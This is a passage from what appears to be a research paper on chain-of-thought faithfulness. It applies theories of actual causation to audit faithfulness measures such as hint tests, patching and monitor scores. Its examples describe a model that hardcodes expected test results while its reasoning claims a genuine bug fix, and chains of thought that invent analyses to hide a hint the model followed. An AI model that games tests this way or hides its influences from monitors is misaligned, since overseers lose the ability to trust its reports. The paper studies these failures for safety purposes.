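### Which alternatives count

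Franklin-Hall objects that we can't apply proportionality until someone has chosen the variables, and that philosophers like Woodward allow almost any variable. For example, if a car crashes on a bend, we could describe its speed with a variable whose values are "50 mph" and "20 mph", or with one whose values are "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". With either variable, one value goes with a crash and the other with a safe journey, so both fit perfectly and proportionality gives no reason to prefer the more general one.

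Requiring the values to cover every possibility would rule out the first variable, which ignores all other speeds, but it creates the opposite problem. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her brain. Then "a red target, food, tickling or stimulation" fits her pecking better than "a red target" does, but almost nobody would call it a better explanation.

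According to Rubenstein, Woodward replies that scientists have reasons to keep such causes separate. The causes work through different pathways, and we can change one without the others. This reply applies well to language models because researchers can examine their pathways. A professor's remark and an answer key in the metadata can each move a model to B, and "something in the prompt pointed to B" would cover both. But Zaman and Srivastava found that the metadata hint usually had a larger direct effect on the answer, while the professor's remark also acted through the written reasoning. This difference is a reason to report the two hints as separate causes, and to group professors with students only if their remarks act by the same route.

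The reply doesn't fully remove the difficulty. No two runs are exactly alike inside, so experimenters must again choose a level of detail to decide whether two remarks take "the same route". They can at least state which alternatives they tried. A test of whether the answer depended on the professor's remark as opposed to no remark doesn't support the claim that it depended on the professor's remark as opposed to a student's.

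### A virtue of explanations

In *Against Proportionality*, Shapiro and Sober (2012) reject the idea that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. In their example, as Woodward describes it, Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, the claim "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more specific than necessary, since X = 22 would also have made Y 6, but it would be odd to call the claim false.

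Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a virtue that explanations have in degrees. This seems right for models too. Suppose a chain of thought attributes an answer to a professor's endorsement when anyone's endorsement would have had the same effect. The explanation identifies a real cause but describes it too narrowly. If the chain of thought instead cites a calculation the model never did, the stated cause didn't produce the answer at all. A faithfulness measure that gave both explanations the same score would miss an important difference.

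Others go further and consider proportionality a matter of conversation. As Rubenstein explains, Thomas Bontly argued that a speaker who mentions a detail implies that it was relevant, so an over-specific claim can be true but misleading. Even if proportionality is only a matter of conversation, it still matters for a chain of thought. People read a chain of thought to decide whether to trust an answer or how to correct the model, and they will act on its implications as well as its explicit claims.

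How much detail people need from an explanation may depend on what they want to do. Kinney and Lombrozo imagine that one brand of cigarettes causes slightly more cancer than the rest. A causal variable that included the brand would be more informative, but someone who just wants to avoid cancer only needs to know that smoking causes it. Woodward had wanted proportionality not to depend on individual interests. For language models, part of this disagreement goes away once we specify the effect we are explaining and the alternatives we have in mind. A user may only want to know whether someone else's opinion changed the answer, while a developer may want to know whether academic titles make the model more likely to give in. These are different questions, and experiments can test whether a description fits each one.

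## A definition of faithfulness and an audit of the measures

An explanation that satisfies a user may be too coarse for a developer, so we can't call an explanation faithful without saying what it is for. We also have to say which run it is about and which causal model we are using, since Suzy's throw stops looking like a cause if the model leaves out the rocks. Once we have specified all three, we can combine the lessons of the test cases into one definition. It doesn't come from any single author, but each part of it rules out a mistake in some existing measure.

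### The definition

Take a run, a causal model of that run, a contrast (this answer rather than that one) and a purpose. An explanation is faithful relative to these if:

1. every factor it cites as a cause was an actual cause of the answer, or part of one;
2. it leaves out no cause that matters for the purpose;
3. the route it describes is the one that operated;
4. it makes clear which causes worked only together and which would each have been enough;
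5. it describes each cause in as much detail as the answer depended on, and no more.

The contrast matters because a question such as "Why B?" is ambiguous. If someone wants to know why the model chose B rather than A, a professor's remark may be the full explanation. If they want to know why it answered with a single letter rather than a paragraph, the cause is the format of the question it was given, and the remark is irrelevant.

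We can use Halpern's modified definition of "actual cause", which allows for parts of causes. It counts a switch as a cause, but this does little harm here because a faithful explanation must also describe the route. If an opening sentence makes the model round up, and adding the tens and units would also have led to 95, a faithful explanation can describe the sentence as selecting the method but not as the source of the 95.

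Some failures are worse than others, so saying which condition an explanation fails is more informative than giving it a single score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that also depends on choices someone has to state. For a given model, family of interventions and tolerance, a set of attribution scores is faithful if it predicts the effects of those interventions within the tolerance. The model must also have been trained on similarly altered states, so that the effects don't merely reflect its unfamiliarity with them. This definition is precise and testable, but with a badly chosen family of interventions it can count the wrong scores as faithful. Suppose a model gets the total of 36 and 59 only from two written steps, either of which is enough, and the family contains only deletions of single steps. Scores of zero for both steps then predict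 every effect perfectly. They fail once we add the deletion of both steps, but we need a theory of causation to know that we should add it.

### Three explanations of the same sum

A chain of thought usually states a calculation without saying what caused the answer. To assess it as an explanation, we have to read it as claiming that its steps led to the answer, which is how most people read it anyway. Here are three explanations of why a model that wrote two correct calculations answered 95 rather than some other number:

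- *One step:* It rounded 59 up to 60, added 36 and took away one.
- *Internal sum:* The network added the numbers itself, and the written steps played no part.
- *Two steps:* Both written steps supplied the total, and either would have been enough.

| How the run worked | One step | Internal sum | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | incomplete | false | faithful |
| Text ignored | false | faithful | false |
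| All together | incomplete | partly false | incomplete |
| Standby | incomplete | false | faithful |

The model wrote the same text on all four runs. Faithfulness isn't a property of the text alone, because the same chain of thought can be a good explanation on one run and a false one on another.

On the standby run, the two-step explanation can leave out the network's ability to do the sum, because that ability caused nothing. When the one-step explanation is incomplete, it is also too detailed, because the answer didn't depend on the rounding.

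### Predicting what the model would do

Under a rival definition, an explanation is faithful if it helps people predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns this into a test and a training method. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question and the first model's chain of thought and answer. It then predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

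This test is attractive because anyone can check a prediction without access to the network or agreement about causation, and it doesn't reward an explanation merely for sounding sensible. To keep the simulator from relying on its own knowledge, Hase and Potts restricted one set of changed questions to those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator needed the chain to make sense of the model's behaviour. Training improved the simulator's predictions on such questions by about two percentage points.

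Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithfulness more generally as *self-consistency*, a match between how a model describes its behaviour and how it behaves. They propose changing the factors described as decisive in the chain and checking whether the answer changes as the chain implies. One advantage over planting a hint is that the explanation determines what the experimenter tests.

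Both standards go wrong when a cause has a backup. Suppose a model has to choose between A and B, and a professor endorses B. The model defers to the professor without analysing the question, though it would have worked out B for itself if nobody had said anything. Compare two chains it might write:

| Chain of thought | Likely prediction without the professor | Actual answer without the professor | Verdict of the prediction test |
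|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm following the professor." | A | B | unfaithful |
| An invented analysis that favours B | B | B | faithful |

The test rejects the true account and accepts the false one. If cases like this were common in training, they could teach a model to leave out hints it follows but doesn't need. The test proposed by Pres and colleagues would also reject the honest chain, since removing the factor described there as decisive leaves the answer at B.

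A model can become self-consistent by changing either its descriptions or its behaviour to match the other. Pres and colleagues see both as useful, but warn that a model might also pass a consistency test by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. When a description is of a run that has already happened, the behaviour can't change, so only the description can be wrong.

Prediction is nevertheless the better standard for someone deciding whether to use a model. A bank screening loan applications cares more about how the model will treat future applicants than about which of two sufficient reasons it used for the last one. That reason matters more to an applicant who is appealing the decision.

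### Depending on the written text

Other researchers call reasoning faithful when the answer depends on it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, offer one of the more careful versions. They combine two requirements:

- *Consistency:* The reasoning, any further explanation and the answer all support the same position, or the text openly justifies a change of position.
- *Influence:* If someone starts the model off with flawed reasoning for a different position, its subsequent reasoning or its answer changes position.

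A model passes a question if its text is consistent both with and without the inserted flawed reasoning, and if that reasoning has an influence. Han and colleagues exclude cases in which the inserted reasoning supports the position the model already held, because those cases can't show whether the reasoning had an influence. They tested twelve open models on 7,186 questions in seven areas and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent.

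The consistency requirement is useful on its own. If a chain argues for A throughout and the model then answers B without comment, the argument can't be how the model reached B, whatever happened inside the network. But *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* points out that a consistent chain may still be a rationalization. Han and colleagues add the influence requirement to exclude that possibility. They present their test as a behavioural substitute for reading a complete explanation off a network's activations, which nobody can do.

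But the influence requirement, like Lanham and colleagues' added-mistakes test, penalizes a model for correcting mistakes. A model that got its answer of 95 from its written steps would fail if it rejected an inserted argument for 85 and answered 95 again. RFEval would pass a model that had ignored its own correct steps but followed the inserted false ones. Han and colleagues found the most failures in areas such as mathematics and code, where a model can often reach the right answer another way. Such corrections could account for some of the failures, but not for the inconsistent outputs that make up most of them.

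*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, concludes more cautiously that reasoning text is weak evidence about the underlying computation if changing the text rarely changes the answer. Such a result justifies further tests, but it doesn't show that the text played no part in producing the answer.

Dependence is the better standard for people who want to control a model by editing its reasoning, such as the doctor who corrects a checklist. It is also a reasonable goal for developers who want models without hidden routes to an answer, although they should still want the model to object when an edit is wrong.

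### Helping a monitor

Companies increasingly use language models to read other models' chains of thought and look for misconduct. A third standard judges a chain by whether it helps such a monitor. In one task from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a model must repair faulty code and is rewarded if the code passes a set of visible tests. The model can cheat by writing a table that returns the expected results, while its chain of thought describes a genuine search for the bug. To detect this, a monitor needs some sign of the table in the chain, and an exact account of every other influence on the code would help it little.

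Hase and Potts measure monitoring with hints. The monitor has to identify the runs in which a hint changed the answer, and they score it by:

score = √(share of influenced runs it catches × share of other runs it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of the influenced runs and clears 60% of the others scores about 0.73. One that flags every run scores 0, so the model can't raise the score by mentioning every hint, whether or not it influenced the answer. The training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. The improvement didn't extend to hints that argued against an option, so a model that learns to disclose one kind of influence may still fail to disclose another.

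Monitoring and faithful explanation differ most clearly when a plan goes unused. A model might plan to write the table of expected results if its honest repair fails. If the repair works, the plan has no effect on the final code, so a faithful explanation of the code can leave out the plan, just as a faithful explanation of the shattered bottle can leave out Billy. The plan still matters for monitoring, because the next repair may fail.

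Usefulness to a monitor is therefore the better standard for overseeing a model that may be dangerous, but it is a poor standard for determining what happened on a particular run, because a chain of thought can alert a monitor to a hint and still misdescribe the hint's effect.

### An audit of the measures

Measures of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls their validation an open problem. Different measures can give the same model very different scores. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested two chat models on commonsense questions. On a measure based on Shapley values, the model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.89 and the one with 27 billion scored 0.15. On the paper's own measure, based on activation patching, the same models scored 0.39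 and 0.37.

We can't settle such disagreements by taking an average, but we can check which causal distinctions each measure is able to make. In the table, a measure passes on:

- *preemption* if it credits a cause that had a backup ready;
- *overdetermination* if it credits each of several active causes that were enough alone;
- *idle backups* if it gives them no credit;
- *switches* if it distinguishes an event that selected a route from one that supplied the answer;
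- *proportionality* if it tests whether a description has the right amount of detail.

| Measure | Preemption | Overdetermination | Idle backups | Switches | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham's four tests | No: the edit can start the backup | Partly: dots replace all the steps together, but other causes inside the network remain | No: an internal backup and an active internal cause give the same result | No: the answer survives a change to either | Partly: they vary wording and content, but a backup can hide the effect |
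| Single-step removal | No: a backup can replace the step | No: another step still gives the answer | Yes, but active redundant steps get no credit either | No: the answer survives a change to either | No: it removes the whole step |
| True-Thinking Score | Partly: it misses steps that the network can replace internally | Partly: redundant and indispensable steps can get the same score | No: it credits a step that would work if earlier ones failed | No: a switch and a step with an internal backup both score about 0 | No: it never changes the wording alone |
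| Hint disclosure | No: it discards runs where the answer would have been the same | No: it discards these runs too | Mostly: it discards runs where the hint did nothing, except when the answer changed by chance | No: it discards hints that change only the method | No: it compares the hint only with no hint |
| Frozen-attention patching | Yes, if the backup needs attention to shift | No: another active source can still supply the total | Yes, if freezing keeps the backup off | No: with the other route held off, a switch looks like a source | No: it changes a value, not the level of detail |
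| Noising | Only if the backup compensates incompletely | No: another component is enough | Yes, but active redundant components may get no credit either | No: the answer survives a change to either | Only if the new value comes from a near alternative |
| Denoising | Yes: the restored output brings back the answer | Yes: either restored output is enough | Yes for restored outputs, but restored inputs can start the backup | No: restoring a switch can bring back the answer if only one route works | Only if the altered run is a near alternative |
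| Co-ablation | Indirectly: it finds backups that a researcher can then freeze | No: active redundant components and idle backups get the same score | No: it is designed to give backups high scores | No: a switch matters more once one route has gone | No: it removes whole components |
| Attribution graphs | Yes, between features | Yes, if both features survive pruning | Yes: an inactive feature has no edge | No: frozen attention hides what selected the route | No: the scores rise as the graph includes more features |

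The entries for attribution graphs mostly concern their edges, because the completeness and replacement scores don't check any particular causal claim.

Denoising does best on the first three distinctions, but it misses causes that work only in combination, so it can't replace the other measures. A researcher could begin by restoring each component's original output to find which ones can supply the answer, then remove components, singly and in groups, while holding the rest at their original activations. The researcher could then test near alternatives to decide how much detail to include. To identify a switch, the researcher would also have to check whether its other position leads to the same answer by another route.

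*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses a related procedure for physical systems. It replaces both the cause and any preempted actions with actions that do nothing, then applies the but-for test. This works for Suzy and Billy, since the bottle survives if neither throws. Removing an idle component is much the same as holding its output at zero, but removing an active second cause takes away something that helped produce the outcome. The researcher must therefore know which components were idle before removing them, whereas holding every component at its actual value doesn't require that knowledge.

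Tests that insert a single word, like the one Siegel and colleagues used, share the weaknesses of hint tests. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and adding the word "secretly" may make the model decide that Jordan wants to take the credit. If the story also mentioned that Jordan deleted the colleague's name from the report, either detail alone might be enough for the model to reach that conclusion, and the test would penalize an explanation that correctly cites both.

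Yeo and colleagues use denoising differently. They have a model answer a question and then explain its answer, restore activations at each position and layer, and measure how much each restoration helps recover the answer and the explanation. The explanation scores well if the two patterns are similar. A false explanation can score well, because the test only checks whether the answer and the explanation draw on the same parts of the network. When a model adds 36 and 59 and falsely claims that it carried the one, both the claim and the answer depend on those two numbers. Comparing layers as well as words makes the test stricter, but Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously defined how fine the comparison should be.

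### Theorists disagree about causation

We can define faithfulness in terms of actual causation even though philosophers still disagree about what actual causation is. Most existing measures already rely on a theory of causation, the but-for test. Almost everyone who works on the subject agrees that this test misses preempting causes, and hardly anyone defends it, so replacing it with a better theory is an improvement even if some people dispute that theory.

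The disputes also matter less when an explanation describes what each factor did. Theorists disagree about whether a sentence that selects between two methods is a cause of the answer, but they can all accept that it selected the method and that either method would have led to 95. Similarly, they can agree that two sufficient steps both supplied the total, even if they disagree about whether each step is a cause or part of one.

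This reply works only if the causal model has variables for the routes inside the network, because without them we can't describe what each factor did. Until someone finds those routes, we won't know whether a chain of thought with a possible backup is a faithful explanation.

### Networks are continuous

The standard examples use events that either happen or don't, while a network computes with numbers that can vary by tiny amounts. Almost every activation has at least a slight effect on the activations computed from it. If the outcome is the exact probability the model assigns to 95, to ten decimal places, nearly everything in the run is a but-for cause.

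Lee and Bareinboim discuss the same worry about ordinary events. If we describe a bottle's shattering by the position of every fragment, a light breeze becomes one of its causes. They reply that the question determines how finely to describe the outcome. Someone who asks why the bottle shattered wants to know why it didn't stay whole, so all the ways of shattering count as one outcome. Likewise, someone who asks why a model answered 95 rather than 85 doesn't care about the tenth decimal place.

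The possible alternatives to a cause are harder to limit. A light switch has one other position, but an activation could have had any number of other values. Almost any component would ruin the answer if set to some extreme value, so allowing every value would make almost every component count as a cause. It is sensible to allow only values that the component takes in ordinary runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that similar states occurred during the model's training, which has much the same effect.

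Urbaniak and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary by giving each alternative value a probability. They also assign probabilities to witness sets and average over them. A component scores high if it makes a difference for many plausible alternatives and witness sets, and low if it does so only in unlikely conditions. In their example, a person drops a lit match near a petrol station. If the match falls beside a pump, the person is plainly responsible for the fire. If it falls far away and sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the pumps, the person seems less responsible, although dropping the match was an actual cause both times. The score depends on the probabilities chosen, so an explanation based on it should include them.

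### The search takes too long

Finding actual causes can require a very large search. Each variable in a causal model can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed as a witness, or follow its equation, so *n* variables give about 3ⁿ combinations. That is 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for a chain of 144 sentences, the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues.

Cleverer methods can sometimes avoid most of these combinations. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) reports that deciding whether an event is an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is NP-complete. The running time of every known method for such problems grows explosively in the worst case. For productive actual causation, Lee and Bareinboim prove that a computer needs only a moderate amount of memory, but they have no comparable guarantee about time.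 They do prove that the time grows only with the square of the number of variables if the number of variables that can directly affect any one variable and the length of the longest causal path both stay fixed. Neither is small in a language model, where a token can depend on thousands of earlier tokens through dozens of layers.

Several recent algorithms nevertheless go well beyond textbook examples. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every smallest cause of a network's prediction. The algorithm calculates the range of outputs that a group of combinations could produce, instead of testing the combinations one by one. If no output in the range would change the prediction, it discards the group. If the range is inconclusive, it splits the group and tries again.

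| Algorithm | What it finds | Size in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Bareinboim | Whether one event is a productive actual cause, exactly | 20 variables in under a second (median), with at most three direct influences on each |
| Strobel and colleagues | All the smallest causes, exactly | 28 variables within three minutes on every run; two-thirds of runs finished with 30, none with 34 |
| Reyd and colleagues | Approximately all the smallest causes | In Strobel and colleagues' tests, most runs exceeded three minutes with 14 variables, and all did with 16 |
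| Urbaniak and colleagues | A graded score, by sampling | Larger models than an exact search could handle in an hour |

These sizes are for models with simple variables, usually true or false. In Strobel and colleagues' tests, the variables were inputs to the network, not parts of it. Increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 internal units barely changed their algorithm's running time, which suggests that the number of variables is the main obstacle. When they searched only for causes with at most eight parts, almost all runs with up to 38 variables finished, but this limit would have missed about 40% of the causes that the full search found.

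Approximate methods can handle more kinds of model. The basic algorithm from Reyd and colleagues tries small interventions, keeps those that come closest to preventing the outcome, and extends them. It needs only a way to test interventions and an estimate of how close each one came. For a language model, one could rerun the model after each intervention and use the fall in the answer's probability as the estimate. But if two redundant steps are each sufficient for the answer, deleting one leaves the probability unchanged, so the algorithm might discard that deletion before trying the two together.

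Sampling has a similar weakness. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an event's score is above zero exactly when the event is an actual cause. In practice they estimate the score from a limited number of samples, which may miss the dependence if it appears only with a rare witness set.

Another way to make the search easier is to simplify the causal model, but a simpler model can misrepresent the causes. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes a tool that finds the smallest sets of pixels from which an image classifier would still assign the original label. Its causal model has only two levels, with nothing between the pixels and the label, so it can't represent a backup that switches on when the main cause fails. Leaving out connections can also produce false causes. When Strobel and colleagues explained why a network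 had flagged households for a check on their food benefits, treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious.

But we can check an explanation without finding every cause. Its author can name both the causes and the witness set, for example by claiming that the answer changes if we remove both steps while holding the internal sum off. One intervention is enough to test that claim, and a few more can test whether a smaller cause would do. Problems in this class are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. It is therefore reasonable to expect the author of an explanation to find the witness set.

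Showing that an explanation leaves out no important cause remains difficult because it does require a search. Researchers can make the search manageable by first reducing the network to a short list of components. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for name completion in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, few enough for the exact algorithm if we treat each head as either on or off. This search could miss a cause outside the list, so researchers who claim that an explanation is complete should say which components they considered.
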